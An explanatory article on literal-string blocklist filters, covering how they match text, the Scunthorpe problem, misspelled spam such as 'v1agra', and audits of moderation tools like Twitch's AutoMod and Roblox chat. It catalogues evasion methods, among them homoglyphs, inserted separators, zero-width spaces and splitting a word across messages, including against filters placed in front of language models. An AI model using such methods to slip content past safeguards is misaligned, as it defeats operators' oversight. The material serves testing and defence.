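# Literal-string text filters and misspelled, split or foreign-language input

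## What a literal-string filter checks

A literal-string filter is a program that searches text for exact copies of the words and phrases on a list, called a blocklist, and flags the text if it finds one. Moderators of chat rooms use such filters against insults and advertising, mail administrators use them against spam, and companies that run chatbots put them in front of language models, the programs that write a chatbot's replies. After flagging a message, the filter may refuse it, replace the forbidden word with asterisks, or pass the message to a human moderator.

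A well-known weakness of literal-string filters is that they miss altered text, meaning text whose characters someone has changed so that it no longer matches exactly but people, and often language models, can still understand it. For example, a word may be misspelled, split with spaces or replaced by a foreign equivalent.

Let L be the blocklist and x the incoming text. The filter flags x if and only if some string s in L occurs in x, meaning that x = usv for some strings u and v, either of which may be empty. A string is any sequence of characters, including spaces and punctuation. The result doesn't depend on meaning, the sender, or the words on either side of the string. Adding a string to L can therefore add flags but never remove them. A word that fails to match a listed string by one character gets the same result as a word that has nothing in common with it.

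### Substrings, whole words and patterns

Builders use the definition in three forms. Substring matching applies it unchanged, so the listed string may appear anywhere, even inside a longer word. Whole-word matching also requires that the characters just before and after the listed string, if any, not be letters or digits. The third form uses a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes a set of strings, and the filter flags the text if it contains any string in that set.

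The chat service Discord offers all three. In *Auto Moderation*, its documentation for programmers, a bare keyword matches a whole word, an asterisk before or after the keyword loosens the match, and moderators can also write regular expressions of up to 260 characters. Products differ on where a word ends. Discord requires whitespace around the keyword, which, taken literally, would let "crypto!" through a ban on "crypto". *Denied words*, a help page for a chatbot product, describes a filter that ignores punctuation, so the same ban catches "crypto!" but not "cryptography". It is therefore worth testing whole-word matching with a few commas and exclamation marks before relying on it.

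A toy case shows how far the three forms diverge. Suppose a mail administrator wants to stop advertisements for two drugs that spammers have pushed for decades, and puts `viagra` and `cialis` on the blocklist. For the third form the administrator writes this pattern by hand:

`\b(v[i1][a4]gr[a4]|c[i1][a4]l[i1]s)\b`

Square brackets mean "any one of these characters", the vertical bar means "or", and `\b` marks the edge of a word. All three filters ignore capitalization, as most products do.

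| Message | Is it an advertisement? | Substring | Whole word | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy viagra today | yes | flag | flag | flag |
| Buy v1agra today | yes | pass | pass | flag |
| Buy via gra today | yes | pass | pass | pass |
| Try SuperViagra today | yes | flag | pass | pass |
| Ask our specialist today | no | flag | pass | pass |
| My doctor prescribed viagra | no | flag | flag | flag |
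| Lunch at noon? | no | pass | pass | pass |

The substring filter flags the fifth message because "specialist" contains "cialis". The second message is in leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits or symbols, and only the pattern catches it. The pattern describes sixteen strings, eight for each drug, so the administrator could have had the same result by typing all sixteen into the blocklist. A help article from Discord describes a regular expression as "like a bunch of keywords all packed into one", and recommends it to moderators who would otherwise have to think of fifty variations on "free Nitro", a common lure that uses the name of the company's paid subscription. Some patterns describe infinitely many strings, but even those match only the kinds of spelling their author provided for. The pattern here misses "v!agra". Even a short word has far more readable spellings than anyone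 will write down, so a filter that uses patterns will still miss some of them.

### Code points, glyphs and tokens

So far, "the same character" has meant what a person would see as the same on a screen, but a program works with numbers. Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's scripts, assigns each character a number called a code point, and a stored text is a sequence of these numbers. The shape on the screen, called a glyph, comes from the font. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure* explains that the standard deals only with character codes and leaves glyphs to font makers.

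Two strings can look identical but be different to a program. Unicode treats letters from different scripts as distinct characters even when they look the same, and such look-alikes are called homoglyphs. The Latin "a" is code point 97, and the Cyrillic letter that most fonts draw the same way is 1072. In Latin letters, the word "pass" is the sequence 112, 97, 115, 115. With the Cyrillic letter in second place, it becomes 112, 1072, 115, 115, and a filter that looks for the first sequence does not match the second.

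Ordinary typing can also produce different strings for the same word. A reader sees "é" as one character, but it can be stored as the single code point 233 or as two code points, 101 for the plain letter and 769 for the accent over it. Two people typing "café" on different devices can therefore produce strings of different lengths. Capital letters are a more common example. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that separate codes for upper and lower case make text easier to display but harder to compare, so nearly every filter converts capitals to lower case first. This conversion is the simplest case of normalisation, the rewriting of text into a standard form before comparison.

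Before a language model processes a message, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. A common word such as "password" may be a single token, while "passw0rd" is typically split into several. Different models split text differently. A person therefore reads glyphs, the filter compares code points and the model processes token numbers, so a change that matters a great deal in one form may hardly matter in another.

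A literal-string filter compares code points and ignores the rest of the sentence, so a filter that blocks only "password" misses "I forgot my pasw0rd again, can you reset it?" A person recognizes the word without noticing how. Six of its eight letters are there in order, the zero looks like the missing "o", and "forgot" and "reset" would nearly identify the word even if it were blank. A language model can often recognize it too, because it has learned from a large amount of human writing, including typing errors, and uses the surrounding words to interpret a damaged one. A longer blocklist reduces the number of misspellings the filter misses, but the filter still can't use context.

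### Recall, precision and false positive rate

Comparing filters requires counting two kinds of mistake separately: forbidden messages that the filter misses (false negatives, FN) and permitted messages that it flags (false positives, FP). The correct results are forbidden messages that it flags (true positives, TP) and permitted messages that it leaves alone (true negatives, TN). These four counts give three ratios.

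- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of forbidden messages that the filter flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged messages that are in fact forbidden.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of permitted messages that the filter flags.

For the seven messages above, four of them advertisements, the figures are these:

| Filter | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
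|---|---|---|---|
| Substring | 2/4 | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| Whole word | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Regular expression | 2/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the table and in general, substring matching flags every text that whole-word matching flags with the same blocklist. Switching from substrings to whole words can therefore lower recall and the false positive rate or leave them unchanged, but it can't raise either. Precision may rise or fall. The table's seven messages are invented, so they don't show how either method would perform on real traffic.

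Precision also depends on how rare forbidden messages are. If a share p of all messages is forbidden, recall is r and the false positive rate is f, then precision equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). Suppose 1% of a million messages are forbidden, and a filter has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 9,000 forbidden messages and 9,900 permitted ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. A vendor who quotes only recall, or tests on a sample that is half spam, hasn't shown how many permitted messages the filter will flag in real use.

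### The Scunthorpe problem

In April 1996, the RISKS Digest, a long-running bulletin on computer failures, reported that Doug Blackie had tried to open an account with the internet provider AOL and had given his home town as Scunthorpe, in the north of England. AOL's registration program rejected the name because its second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. After discussions with AOL's staff in Dublin, Blackie found that he could register if he spelled the town "Sconthorpe". Engineers have called this kind of false alarm the Scunthorpe problem ever since.

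The filter in the anecdote made both errors. It refused an innocent word because of a string inside it, and changing one letter was enough to get past it. In 2004, Hotmail rejected the surname of Craig Cockburn, a software specialist in Scotland. It at first advised him to replace the "o" with a zero, a leetspeak spelling that would get around its own rule. His job title also caused trouble in his workplace email because, as in the toy filter example, "specialist" contains "cialis".

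In May 2020, Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister, dominated the news for almost a week. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a Guardian report that Twitter's anti-pornography filter had kept his name out of the list of trending topics. The filter blocked only the correct spelling, so misspellings such as "#cummnings" and "#dominiccummigs", which people still understood, trended instead.

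Whole-word matching prevents most of these false matches. It does not flag "Scunthorpe" or "specialist" because of a blocked string inside the word. Discord's guide for moderators gives the example of the keyword "cat", which flags "scathing" and "locate" if it has an asterisk on both sides, but not if it has none. Another option is to keep substring matching and add a list of exceptions, which Discord also allows, up to a hundred entries for a custom keyword rule. Exceptions work only for names that somebody has thought to add, usually after a complaint.

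Whole-word matching depends on word boundaries, which the sender controls. It misses "SuperViagra" because there is no boundary before "Viagra". Splitting the word, as in "via gra", defeats both whole-word and substring matching. A substring filter can catch the split word if it deletes all the spaces before searching, since "buyviagratoday" still contains the listed string. A whole-word filter can't do this, because deleting the spaces removes the boundaries and turns the message into one long word. Returning to substring matching brings back the Scunthorpe problem, and deleting the spaces makes it worse because false matches can now span two words. If "cat" is on the blocklist, for example, "music at noon" becomes "musicatnoon" and matches.

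Whole-word matching doesn't help either when the innocent use is itself a whole word, like the doctor's prescription in the table. In March 2025 the US Defense Department marked more than 26,000 images for removal in a purge of material on diversity, equity and inclusion, as Copp, Baldor and Vineys (2025) reported in *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge*. According to the version carried by NBC Boston, some photographs appeared to be on the list only because their files included the word "gay". They included pictures of service members with that surname and of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The reporters inferred the cause from the database and do not describe how the images were selected. If they are right, whole-word matching would not have spared those pictures, because "gay" appeared as a complete word in a name.

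Thirty years after AOL, people still change names because of text filters. The game publisher Chaosium renamed one of its monsters in 2026 and gave two reasons, automated filters and the comfort of players at the table (Girdwood, 2026, *Why Chaosium changed Shub-Niggurath to Shub-Gorath for Old Ones Origins*).

### Why such filters remain in use

Although blocklists miss some unwanted text and flag some harmless text, large vendors still sell them alongside trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples which messages to flag. *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes an exact-match filter that checks both the prompts sent to a language model and its responses. The filter holds up to 10,000 custom entries of up to three words each, and AWS lists it beside filters for banned topics and sensitive information.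 Microsoft tells customers that its classifiers are sufficient for most moderation and suggests a blocklist for terms specific to one customer's case. Amazon's page gives the example of a competitor's product name, which a general classifier is not designed to flag but a customer can block with one list entry.

Speed and cost are important reasons to use a literal-string filter. In 1975 Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published an algorithm that merges an entire blocklist into a single table, so a program reads each message only once, whether the list holds ten words or ten thousand. Running a neural network over the same message takes far more computation. Microsoft lets customers avoid some of that computation with a setting that stops the analysis at the first blocklist match, before the classifier runs.

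The other advantage is control. The same text always gets the same result, and when someone complains, the operator can point to the entry responsible. Microsoft's service returns the matched entry along with the verdict. In Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*, which covers the company's hosted language models, the customer marks each entry as an exact match or a regular expression, so whoever maintains the list can see which entries are literal words and which are patterns. The list is also easy to change. Discord advises moderators to add keywords during a raid, when a crowd of accounts joins a community to disrupt it. At Microsoft an edit usually takes effect within five minutes. Retraining a classifier to ignore one surname is a much larger job, and its side effects are hard to foresee.

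Vendors can limit inspection by keeping their word lists private. When Discord introduced preset lists of insults and sexual terms, it kept the contents private so that users could not work around them, TechSpot reported. This secrecy offers limited protection, because anyone who can send messages can test which spellings the filter blocks.

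## How altered spellings escape a blocklist

To get a blocked word past a filter, a sender can replace, drop, double or swap letters, or put other characters between them. If `viagra` is on the blocklist, a substring filter looks for those six code points in an unbroken sequence, so one change within the sequence prevents a match. People can still recognize many altered spellings, but an advertisement has to be readable to sell anything, so the sender can only use changes that leave the word legible.

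### Replaced letters

Substitution replaces one or more of the six characters in "viagra" without changing its length. "v1agra" differs in the second position, and "vi@gr@" differs in the third and sixth. A homoglyph such as the Cyrillic "a" takes no extra effort to read, but leetspeak is visible and takes some interpreting.

*R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5* (Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras, 2008) traces leetspeak to the early 1980s and attributes its main development to filter evasion, password-making, gaming and hacking. The name comes from "elite", a status on the bulletin boards of the time, which were computers people dialled into to exchange messages and files.

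The three psychologists tested whether readers recognize a leetspeak word immediately or only after deciphering it. They showed Spanish students a row of hash marks for half a second, then a string for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to report seeing it, and then a string in capitals. The students pressed a button to say whether this last string was a real word. People answer faster when the brief string helps them recognize the word. In one experiment, 24 students who knew no leetspeak took 558 milliseconds on average to accept words such as MATERIAL after a glimpse of the word itself, and 563 after a glimpse of M4T3R14L, a difference well within chance. They took 599 after M6T2R76L, whose digits don't resemble the missing letters. The digits in M4T3R14L helped because they look like the letters they replace, and letter-like symbols such as "€" for "E" helped just as much.

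The students always saw the intact word a moment later, though, and never had to read a sentence in leetspeak. Sentences with wrong letters in them are much harder going. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, cite a 1975 experiment by Rayner and Kaiser that put a price on each kind of replacement:

| Replacement | "problem" becomes | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
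| Similar letters inside the word | pncblem | 2 times normal |
| Similar letters at the end | problnc | 2 times normal |
| Similar letter at the start | qroblem | 2.5 times normal |
| Dissimilar letters inside or at the end | prkylem, problky | 3 times normal |
| Dissimilar letters at the start | fyoblem | 4 times normal |

Comprehension suffered as well, except with similar letters inside the word. The two results differ partly because one task used a glimpse of a single word and the other a whole sentence. They may also differ because wrong letters, unlike digits or symbols, suggest other words. Perea and colleagues found that people answered faster after a glimpse containing meaningless symbols (581 milliseconds) than after one containing wrong letters (607). In any case, a spammer who disguises one word in an otherwise normal message requires only a little of this extra effort from the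 reader.

### Missing letters

A filter that looks for "viagra" misses versions with a dropped letter, such as "vagra" or "viagr". English can lose many letters and stay readable, and Wolfram Science's *[Redundancy in] text* gives the rule of thumb that a text typically remains intelligible until about half its characters are gone.

Keeping a word's consonants helps adult readers recognize it more than keeping its vowels does. In *Tracking the Emergence of the Consonant Bias in Visual-Word Recognition* (2014), Soares, Perea and Comesaña ran the same sort of test with Portuguese university students, using words such as PIRATA ("pirate"). The students answered in 544 milliseconds on average after a glimpse of the word itself, and in 601 after an unrelated string. After a string with the right consonants and wrong vowels, such as "pureto", they took 586. After one with the right vowels and wrong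 consonants, such as "gicala", they took 605, no faster than after the unrelated string. Second-grade children got no such help from the consonants, so the advantage seems to come with practice in reading.

This is why people can often read a text without any vowels. Claude Shannon reported that six people restored an average of 93% of "fact is stranger than fiction" after he removed the vowels and spaces. Eckler (1982) objects in *Compression of English Text* that people would recognize such a trite phrase from very little. He adds that removing half of an ordinary text is likely to cause severe difficulties.

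"Viagra" is a poor candidate for vowel removal because half of its letters are vowels, and the remaining "vgr" could also be read as "vigor", which would fit an advertisement for the drug. "Password" is easier to recognize as "psswrd", which keeps six of its eight letters. According to Live Science's *How are you able to read words without vowels?*, readers think of several words that match the consonants and choose the one that fits the sentence. A reader may therefore recognize the drug in "Buy vgr without a prescription" but not in a subject line containing only "vgr".

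### Doubled and swapped letters

Doubling letters, as in "viiaggra", keeps all the original letters in order, so the reader only has to ignore the extra ones. Doubling a letter inside the word gets it past both substring and whole-word filters. If only the first or last letter is doubled, as in "vviagra" or "viagraa", the text still contains "viagra", so a substring filter flags it but a whole-word filter misses it.

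Swapping changes only the order of a word's letters. In September 2003, a scrambled paragraph circulated online claiming that, according to research at Cambridge University, people can read any word as long as its first and last letters are in place. Matt Davis, who studied language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, had never heard of the research. He published a web page with three news sentences scrambled by the same rule, each harder to read than the one before. The third turns "manslaughter" into "magltheuansr".

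Davis thought the famous paragraph was easy to read for other reasons. Its short words hardly change, and its small grammatical words stay intact. Most of the swaps are between neighbouring letters, they tend to preserve the sound of the word, and none turns a word into another real word, such as "salt" into "slat". The text is also fairly predictable. His correspondents reported that a scrambled Finnish version was very difficult and a Hebrew one incomprehensible. Finnish words are long. Written Hebrew already omits most vowels, so readers have fewer clues to each word. Scrambling may therefore be a less effective way around a blocklist in those languages than in English, although nobody in this exchange measured it.

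Rayner and colleagues measured how swapped letters affect reading speed in English. Thirty students at the University of Durham read eighty sentences in which about 40% of the words had letters swapped, while a camera system tracked their eyes. They read normal text at 255 words a minute. The rate fell to 227 with swaps inside the words, 189 with swaps at the ends, and 163 with swaps at the beginnings, a loss of more than a third. They answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half of them said there had been a few words they didn't understand.

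Based on these figures, "vaigra" should be the easiest to read, "viagar" harder and "ivagra" the hardest. Hanrahan and Fry (2004), in *Spammers, Human Mind Do Battle Over Spelling*, took "vairga" and "vagria" from the spam of the time. Both fit this pattern because they keep the first and last letters in place.

### Inserted separators

A separator between letters, as in "v.i.a.g.r.a", "v i a g r a" or "via-gra", breaks up the string the filter is set to match. The word "viagra" has five gaps between its letters, and one separator in any of them is enough to prevent a match. Readers can still recognize the word because all its letters are there in order, and most people have seen spaced-out lettering on signs and in headings.

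Some separators are invisible. The zero-width space, code point 8203, takes up no room on the screen, so a reader sees "viagra" where a program finds at least seven characters. Spammers got a similar effect in email by putting HTML tags, the codes that control formatting, between the letters. The mail program hides the tags, but a filter that searches the raw message reads them along with the letters.

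Spaces can also interfere with filters that are more sophisticated than a blocklist. Brian Hayes, in American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007), points out that a filter which scores messages token by token may treat "V i a g r a" as six tokens, so it scores each letter instead of the word.

### Would a longer list solve it?

The obvious remedy is to add the altered spellings to the blocklist. For some kinds of change this is quite practical, as a count for "viagra" shows:

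| Change | Example | Number of new strings |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | vaigra | 5 |
| Drop one letter | vagra | 6 |
| Drop one or more vowels | vgr | 7 |
| Double one or more letters | viiaggra | 63 |
| Put one of ten separators, or nothing, in each of the five gaps | v.i-agra | 161,050 |

Fewer than a hundred blocklist entries would cover everything in this table except the spellings with separators. Each of the word's five gaps can hold one of ten separators or none, which gives 11^5, or 161,051, spellings, including the plain word.

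Substitution multiplies in the same way. Rob Cockerham of Sacramento once worked out the total for a web page entitled "There are 600,426,974,379,824,381,952 ways to spell Viagra", and Hayes goes through the calculation. Cockerham first drew up a table of characters that could stand for each letter. He found three for V, twelve for I, seventeen for A, two for G and three for R. The A occurs twice, so the number of spellings by substitution alone is

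3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17 = 62,424.

This total includes the plain spelling and counts capitals separately. For a filter that ignores capitalization, for instance, the twelve characters for I reduce to nine. A computer can easily handle a list of 62,424 strings, but that is over six times as many as Amazon's exact-match filter will hold. A single regular expression could match them all, but it would have the same gap as the administrator's pattern in the toy case. "v!agra" would still get through because Cockerham's twelve characters for I do not include the exclamation mark.

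Cockerham's enormous total comes from insertions. He allowed an extra character in each of seven places, the five gaps and the two ends of the word, and chose it from 192 printable characters. That multiplies the first result by 192^7:

192^7 × 62,424 ≈ 6 × 10^20.

At thirteen characters each, the entries would fill about eight billion terabytes. This calculation only approximates the number of ways past a filter. It assumes an extra character in every place, and allowing some places to stay empty would add about 4%. It also counts characters added before or after the word, which don't hide it from a substring filter. Leaving out those two places reduces the total to 1.6 × 10^16. The list is infeasible with either correction.

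Hayes's better objection is that most of these strings are unreadable. He grants that substitution works reasonably well and that people could probably make out even "V|@6®A" with enough context. But adding random insertions produces strings like `g\/Sl*aT9©rÜ@´`, which he calls "cartoon cursing" and no customer would recognize as the name of a drug. If insertions were unlimited, even "vicar general" would count as a spelling of "viagra".

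He would therefore allow only spaces and punctuation marks as separators and add doubled letters, which Cockerham left out. On this more conservative count, he thinks it safe to say there are at least a million spellings. He doesn't show the working, but the figure is easy to reach. Letting each of the six letters be single or double multiplies 62,424 by 2^6, or 64, which gives almost four million strings without any separators. If people could read only a quarter of them, about a million would be left.

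### What the spammers sent

A million possible spellings would matter less if spammers used only a few of them. Hayes could check because he had kept three years of his own spam, 88,324 messages. At first he assumed that somebody was running a program that made a new spelling for every message. Such a program is easy to write. It needs rules for which characters may replace or separate which letters, and a few refinements would make the results more legible, such as using "6" for "G" among capitals but "9" among lowercase letters. If spammers commonly used such a program, his collection should have been full of spellings that occurred only once.

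Hayes read about 10,000 of the messages and wrote down every variant of "Viagra" he could find, except those that relied on hidden HTML tags. He then used a program to count how often each of the 113 spellings appeared in the whole collection. A few occurred only once. "VtAGGReA", "VttAGGRA" and "VtAGGjRA" appeared within a few days of each other in June 2006 and look like the output of one program, but nothing similar came afterwards. Far more of the spellings recurred, and "V1agra" appeared over 400 times. A variant was typically used for a few months and then disappeared for a while, and several variants tended to come and go together, so Hayes infers that a few people were responsible for most of the mailings.

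The most common spellings by far were "Viagra", "viagra" and "VIAGRA". Hayes found it puzzling that spammers used both plain and disguised spellings, since they need a disguise only if filters block the plain word. His own filter, which was not a simple blocklist, put nearly all of the messages in the junk folder regardless of spelling. A strange spelling can itself be a sign of spam. On a literal-string blocklist, the plain word would have caught more of this spam than any other entry.

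The method makes one-off spellings look rarer than they were. Hayes counted only variants he met in the 10,000 messages he read, about a ninth of the collection, so he missed any spelling that occurred just once in the other 78,000. Even allowing for this, his count doesn't support his original suspicion that a large share of the senders were making a new spelling for each message. If they had been, the 10,000 messages would have contained hundreds or thousands of spellings, and he found 113.

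A longer blocklist would have helped in this inbox. An entry for "v1agra" alone would have flagged more than 400 messages. Each new variant ran for a few months, so an operator who read the incoming spam now and then could have added it while it was still in use. Reading the spam takes the most effort, and Hayes called his own session "bleary-eyed".

The list works because the senders reused the same spellings, which they didn't have to do. If one of them had picked at random from a million readable spellings, a blocklist with all 113 of Hayes's variants would have caught about one message in 9,000, and one with 10,000 variants about one in a hundred. According to Hanrahan and Fry, George Johnson of the New York Times argued that filters would force spammers into worse and worse spelling until nobody could read their messages. That might happen if a filter recognized whole families of spellings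 at once, but a list that blocks them one at a time leaves the sender plenty of others that are just as legible.

Hayes's figures also come from bulk email, where a sender mails the same message for months. A person typing into a chat room or chatbot has no such reason to reuse a spelling, and if the filter blocks "v1agra", they can try "vi-agra" within seconds.

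## Testing a filter with altered text

The operator of a filter can run altered phrases through it and count how many it flags. This test can show which spellings the filter misses before senders discover them.

### One alteration at a time

The test should start from phrases that the filter already flags. If `cialis` isn't on the blocklist, the filter will pass "Buy c1alis today", but it would have passed "Buy cialis today" too, so the result doesn't show whether leetspeak gets past the filter. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) took this precaution in *MTTM* when they tested commercial moderation software. They ran 1,633 abusive messages through Perspective, a Google service that scores text for abuse, and kept the 1,306 that it flagged. They could then attribute Perspective's misses on altered copies to the alterations.

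The tester makes one copy of each phrase for each kind of alteration, changes nothing else in the sentence, and records recall separately for each kind. An average would not show which alterations the filter misses. For example, a filter that flags every swap but no spaced-out words scores 50% on those two alterations combined, the same as a filter that flags half of each.

A filter should be tested with alterations that senders actually use. Wang and colleagues had three people read 2,000 English and Chinese messages from social media, text-message spam and a shopping site. The readers judged 1,476 to be abusive, pornographic or spam, and thought the senders had deliberately disguised 121 of those. More than a third of the disguised messages used a sound-alike, about 15% switched language, and only 4% swapped letters. A filter that missed all 121 but caught the rest would still have reached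 92% recall. A live filter would face a different mixture, since people have more reason to disguise a word once a filter blocks its plain spelling. The alterations tested also have to change with the language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of tests for hate-speech detectors, has separate spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin.

Someone should check that the altered copies are still readable, because a filter does no harm by passing a string nobody understands. Wang and colleagues asked two readers to rate whether 100 altered sentences of each kind, shuffled among the originals, still read as abuse, pornography or spam. The average rating was 4.51 out of 5.

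The tester then applies the same alterations to permitted messages and records a false positive rate for each alteration. For a plain literal-string filter, nearly all these rates will be zero, because altering a permitted word seldom produces a forbidden one. They become important once the operator starts repairing the filter. For example, deleting spaces to catch "via gra" makes a substring filter flag "The train runs via Granada". The permitted sample needs many ordinary messages to give a usable rate, and a separate group of look-alikes such as this one to show where the false alarms will come from.

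Testing a filter on only hateful or only harmless messages can make a bad filter look good. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test messages, about a third of them harmless text that closely resembles hate speech. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, judged 87% of the harmless messages correctly but only 9% of the hateful ones. However, *HateCheck*'s five spelling tests contain only hateful messages, so a filter that flagged every odd spelling would pass all five.

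Wang and colleagues retrained a classifier on 300 disguised abusive messages. Before retraining, it missed more than 40% of messages for most kinds of disguise. Afterwards, it missed at most 6% for any kind, and its accuracy on the original test messages fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%. But they don't report testing it on disguised messages that are permitted, so it may just have learned to treat any disguised message as abusive.

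Recall for each alteration can also reveal something about how a filter works. These are the shares of abusive messages that three companies' products still flagged in Wang and colleagues' test:

| Alteration | Google | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space inside a word | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| Symbol inserted | 43% | 100% | 98% |
| Letter inserted or repeated | 27% | 88% | 44% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 36% | 90% | 45% |

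Baidu and Huawei probably delete spaces and symbols before they examine the text. Wang and colleagues found a Baidu patent that describes removing characters such as asterisks and percent signs. Huawei's product had no comparable defence against an extra letter. The comparison with Google is less reliable, because the test messages were in English for Google and apparently in Chinese for the other two companies. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a filter that deletes spaces loses less information.

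Results from different tests are also hard to compare. When Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020, it flagged 74% of their messages with spaced-out letters, compared with 32% in the test by Wang and colleagues. Röttger and colleagues used a different Perspective score, and their example spaces out only one word, whereas Wang and colleagues altered every word on their target list. A test report should therefore state how much of each message the tester changed. Röttger and colleagues add that a good result shows only that a filter lacks one particular weakness.

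### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

AutoMod screens the chat on Twitch, a live-streaming site, and holds back suspicious messages until a moderator allows or denies them. Shukla, Chong and colleagues tested it between December 2024 and January 2025 for *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025). They opened streams that only they could see and had a chatbot post more than 107,000 comments from four collections of hateful and harmless text. A second bot recorded what appeared in the chat, and a third recorded what AutoMod held. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the researchers created thirty accounts.

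Some messages appeared in neither record. Most of them contained particular slurs, and the researchers suspect that Twitch removes such messages before they reach AutoMod. A tester who looked only at AutoMod's queue would have counted them as misses.

For the spelling test, the researchers picked fifty offensive phrases by hand from a collection of social media posts. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write seven sentences for each phrase, one with the phrase intact and six with it altered. The examples in this table apply the same changes to "viagra":

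| Alteration | Example | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | viagra | 100% |
| Phonetic respelling | viaggra | 42% |
| Spaces | via gra | 22% |
| Punctuation | via.gra | 20% |
| Two or more changes combined | v.ia gra | 14% |
| Letters masked by symbols | v***ra | 4% |
| Letters reversed | argaiv | 0% |

AutoMod recognized some alterations, since a literal-string filter would score about zero on every row below the first. It did much better on a few very common terms. For example, it caught every alteration of the n-word except the reversed one, perhaps because its developers or its training examples had covered more spellings of that word. Terms like this raise the averages, so AutoMod must have caught fewer alterations of the other phrases than the table suggests. When testing a long blocklist, it helps to measure recall for each word as well as for each alteration.

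GPT-4o had instructions to write a different sentence each time, so the wording around the phrase changed along with the spelling. The change in wording probably made little difference, since context had so little effect on AutoMod's results elsewhere in the audit, but reusing one sentence would have removed the doubt. The 0% for reversed words is less worrying than the 4% for masked letters, because reversed words are hard to read.

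The sample was small, with only fifty phrases, all in English. The results for spaces and punctuation differ by one phrase, eleven flagged against ten. Even if the researchers had drawn the fifty at random, a result of 42% would be compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 56%. Twitch describes AutoMod as a machine-learning system, which streamers can supplement with their own blocklists. The percentages therefore describe one product at one time and can't be used to estimate the recall of a word list.

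Spelling explains only a small part of what AutoMod missed. Across the four collections, it flagged 22% of the hateful messages. The researchers had a language model check most of the misses for swear words, and 89.8% contained none. If AutoMod had also flagged every miss that contained one, it would still have caught only about 30% of the hateful messages. The researchers also took 110 offensive posts that AutoMod had passed and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod flagged all 110. The original posts contained no forbidden words, so correcting altered spellings would not have helped AutoMod catch them.

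AutoMod also flagged harmless uses of sensitive words. Twitch's guidelines allow some of these words when the intent is clearly friendly or empowering, so the researchers chose twenty sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in positive, neutral or educational sentences, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. On a collection of veiled hate speech, the strictest setting caught little more than the weakest active one, with recall rising from 5.3% to 6.4%.

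The 98.5% figure applies only to look-alikes. AutoMod's false positive rate on the harmless messages in the four collections was 16%. The pattern also appears outside Twitch. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech while missing hatred in coded language.

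Streamers can run a smaller test without any bots. Twitch lets a program submit a list of messages and reports which ones AutoMod and the channel's blocked terms would permit. Reordered phrases are worth including because a blocked term of several words matches any message that contains all of them, in any order, so a ban on "hi there" also stops "there hi".

### What Roblox users tried

A prepared test contains only the alterations its author thought of. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) instead studied what people do after a filter blocks their text. Roblox is a games platform with many child players, and its chat filter replaces forbidden text with hash marks. The researchers recorded the screen in four popular games for 336 hours and converted the chat window to text, which gave them about 2 million messages from 105,214 users.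 Of these messages, 88,273 contained masked text.

The researchers selected some of the users who had at least seven masked messages and read what each had written around the hash marks. They stopped when three users in a row had shown them nothing new. By then they had read 12,612 messages from 94 users.

Many of these users tried again by respelling the word, typing "@" for "a", spelling out digits or using an abbreviation. Some tested what the filter would accept. When Roblox masked the name of another chat app, one user tried initials, complained about the filter, and then gave the name in two halves.

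The technique that came up most often was to spread a phrase over several lines. If one message is "pass" and the next is "word", a filter that checks each message separately won't find the string "password". A tester should therefore also send some phrases in pieces. AutoMod would probably miss them. Shukla and colleagues sent it 100 hateful posts, and it flagged 35. They then sent the same posts with 100 harmless ones in between, and it flagged the same 35, so the neighbouring messages seem to have had no effect.

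Recall also overstates how often a filter stops a sender who keeps trying new spellings. Suppose a filter flags 80% of altered spellings and each attempt has the same independent chance of being flagged. The chance that it flags five attempts in a row is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so a sender who tries up to five spellings will get the word through about two times in three. Real attempts aren't independent, because senders learn from each block, and they may succeed more often than this.

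The study shows which kinds of evasion exist, but it can't say how common each one is or how often it works. Recall is a share of all the forbidden messages that people sent, and nobody has counted those in the 2 million. The 94 users don't provide a substitute:

- The researchers picked people whom Roblox had already masked repeatedly, which leaves out anyone whose disguises worked from the start.
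- They spread their choice over different games and over heavily and lightly masked users, so that a few prolific people wouldn't dominate. The proportions in the sample therefore differ from those on the platform.
- They stopped when new techniques ran out. That makes sense for a list of techniques, but a technique used once counts as much towards the list as one used a thousand times.

The transcription may have removed some evidence too. To avoid counting the same message twice, the researchers deleted lines that were more than 85% similar to another. "I forgot my password" and "I forgot my passw0rd" differ in one character out of twenty, so they could have deleted a retry like this as a duplicate.

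### False alarms in a million messages

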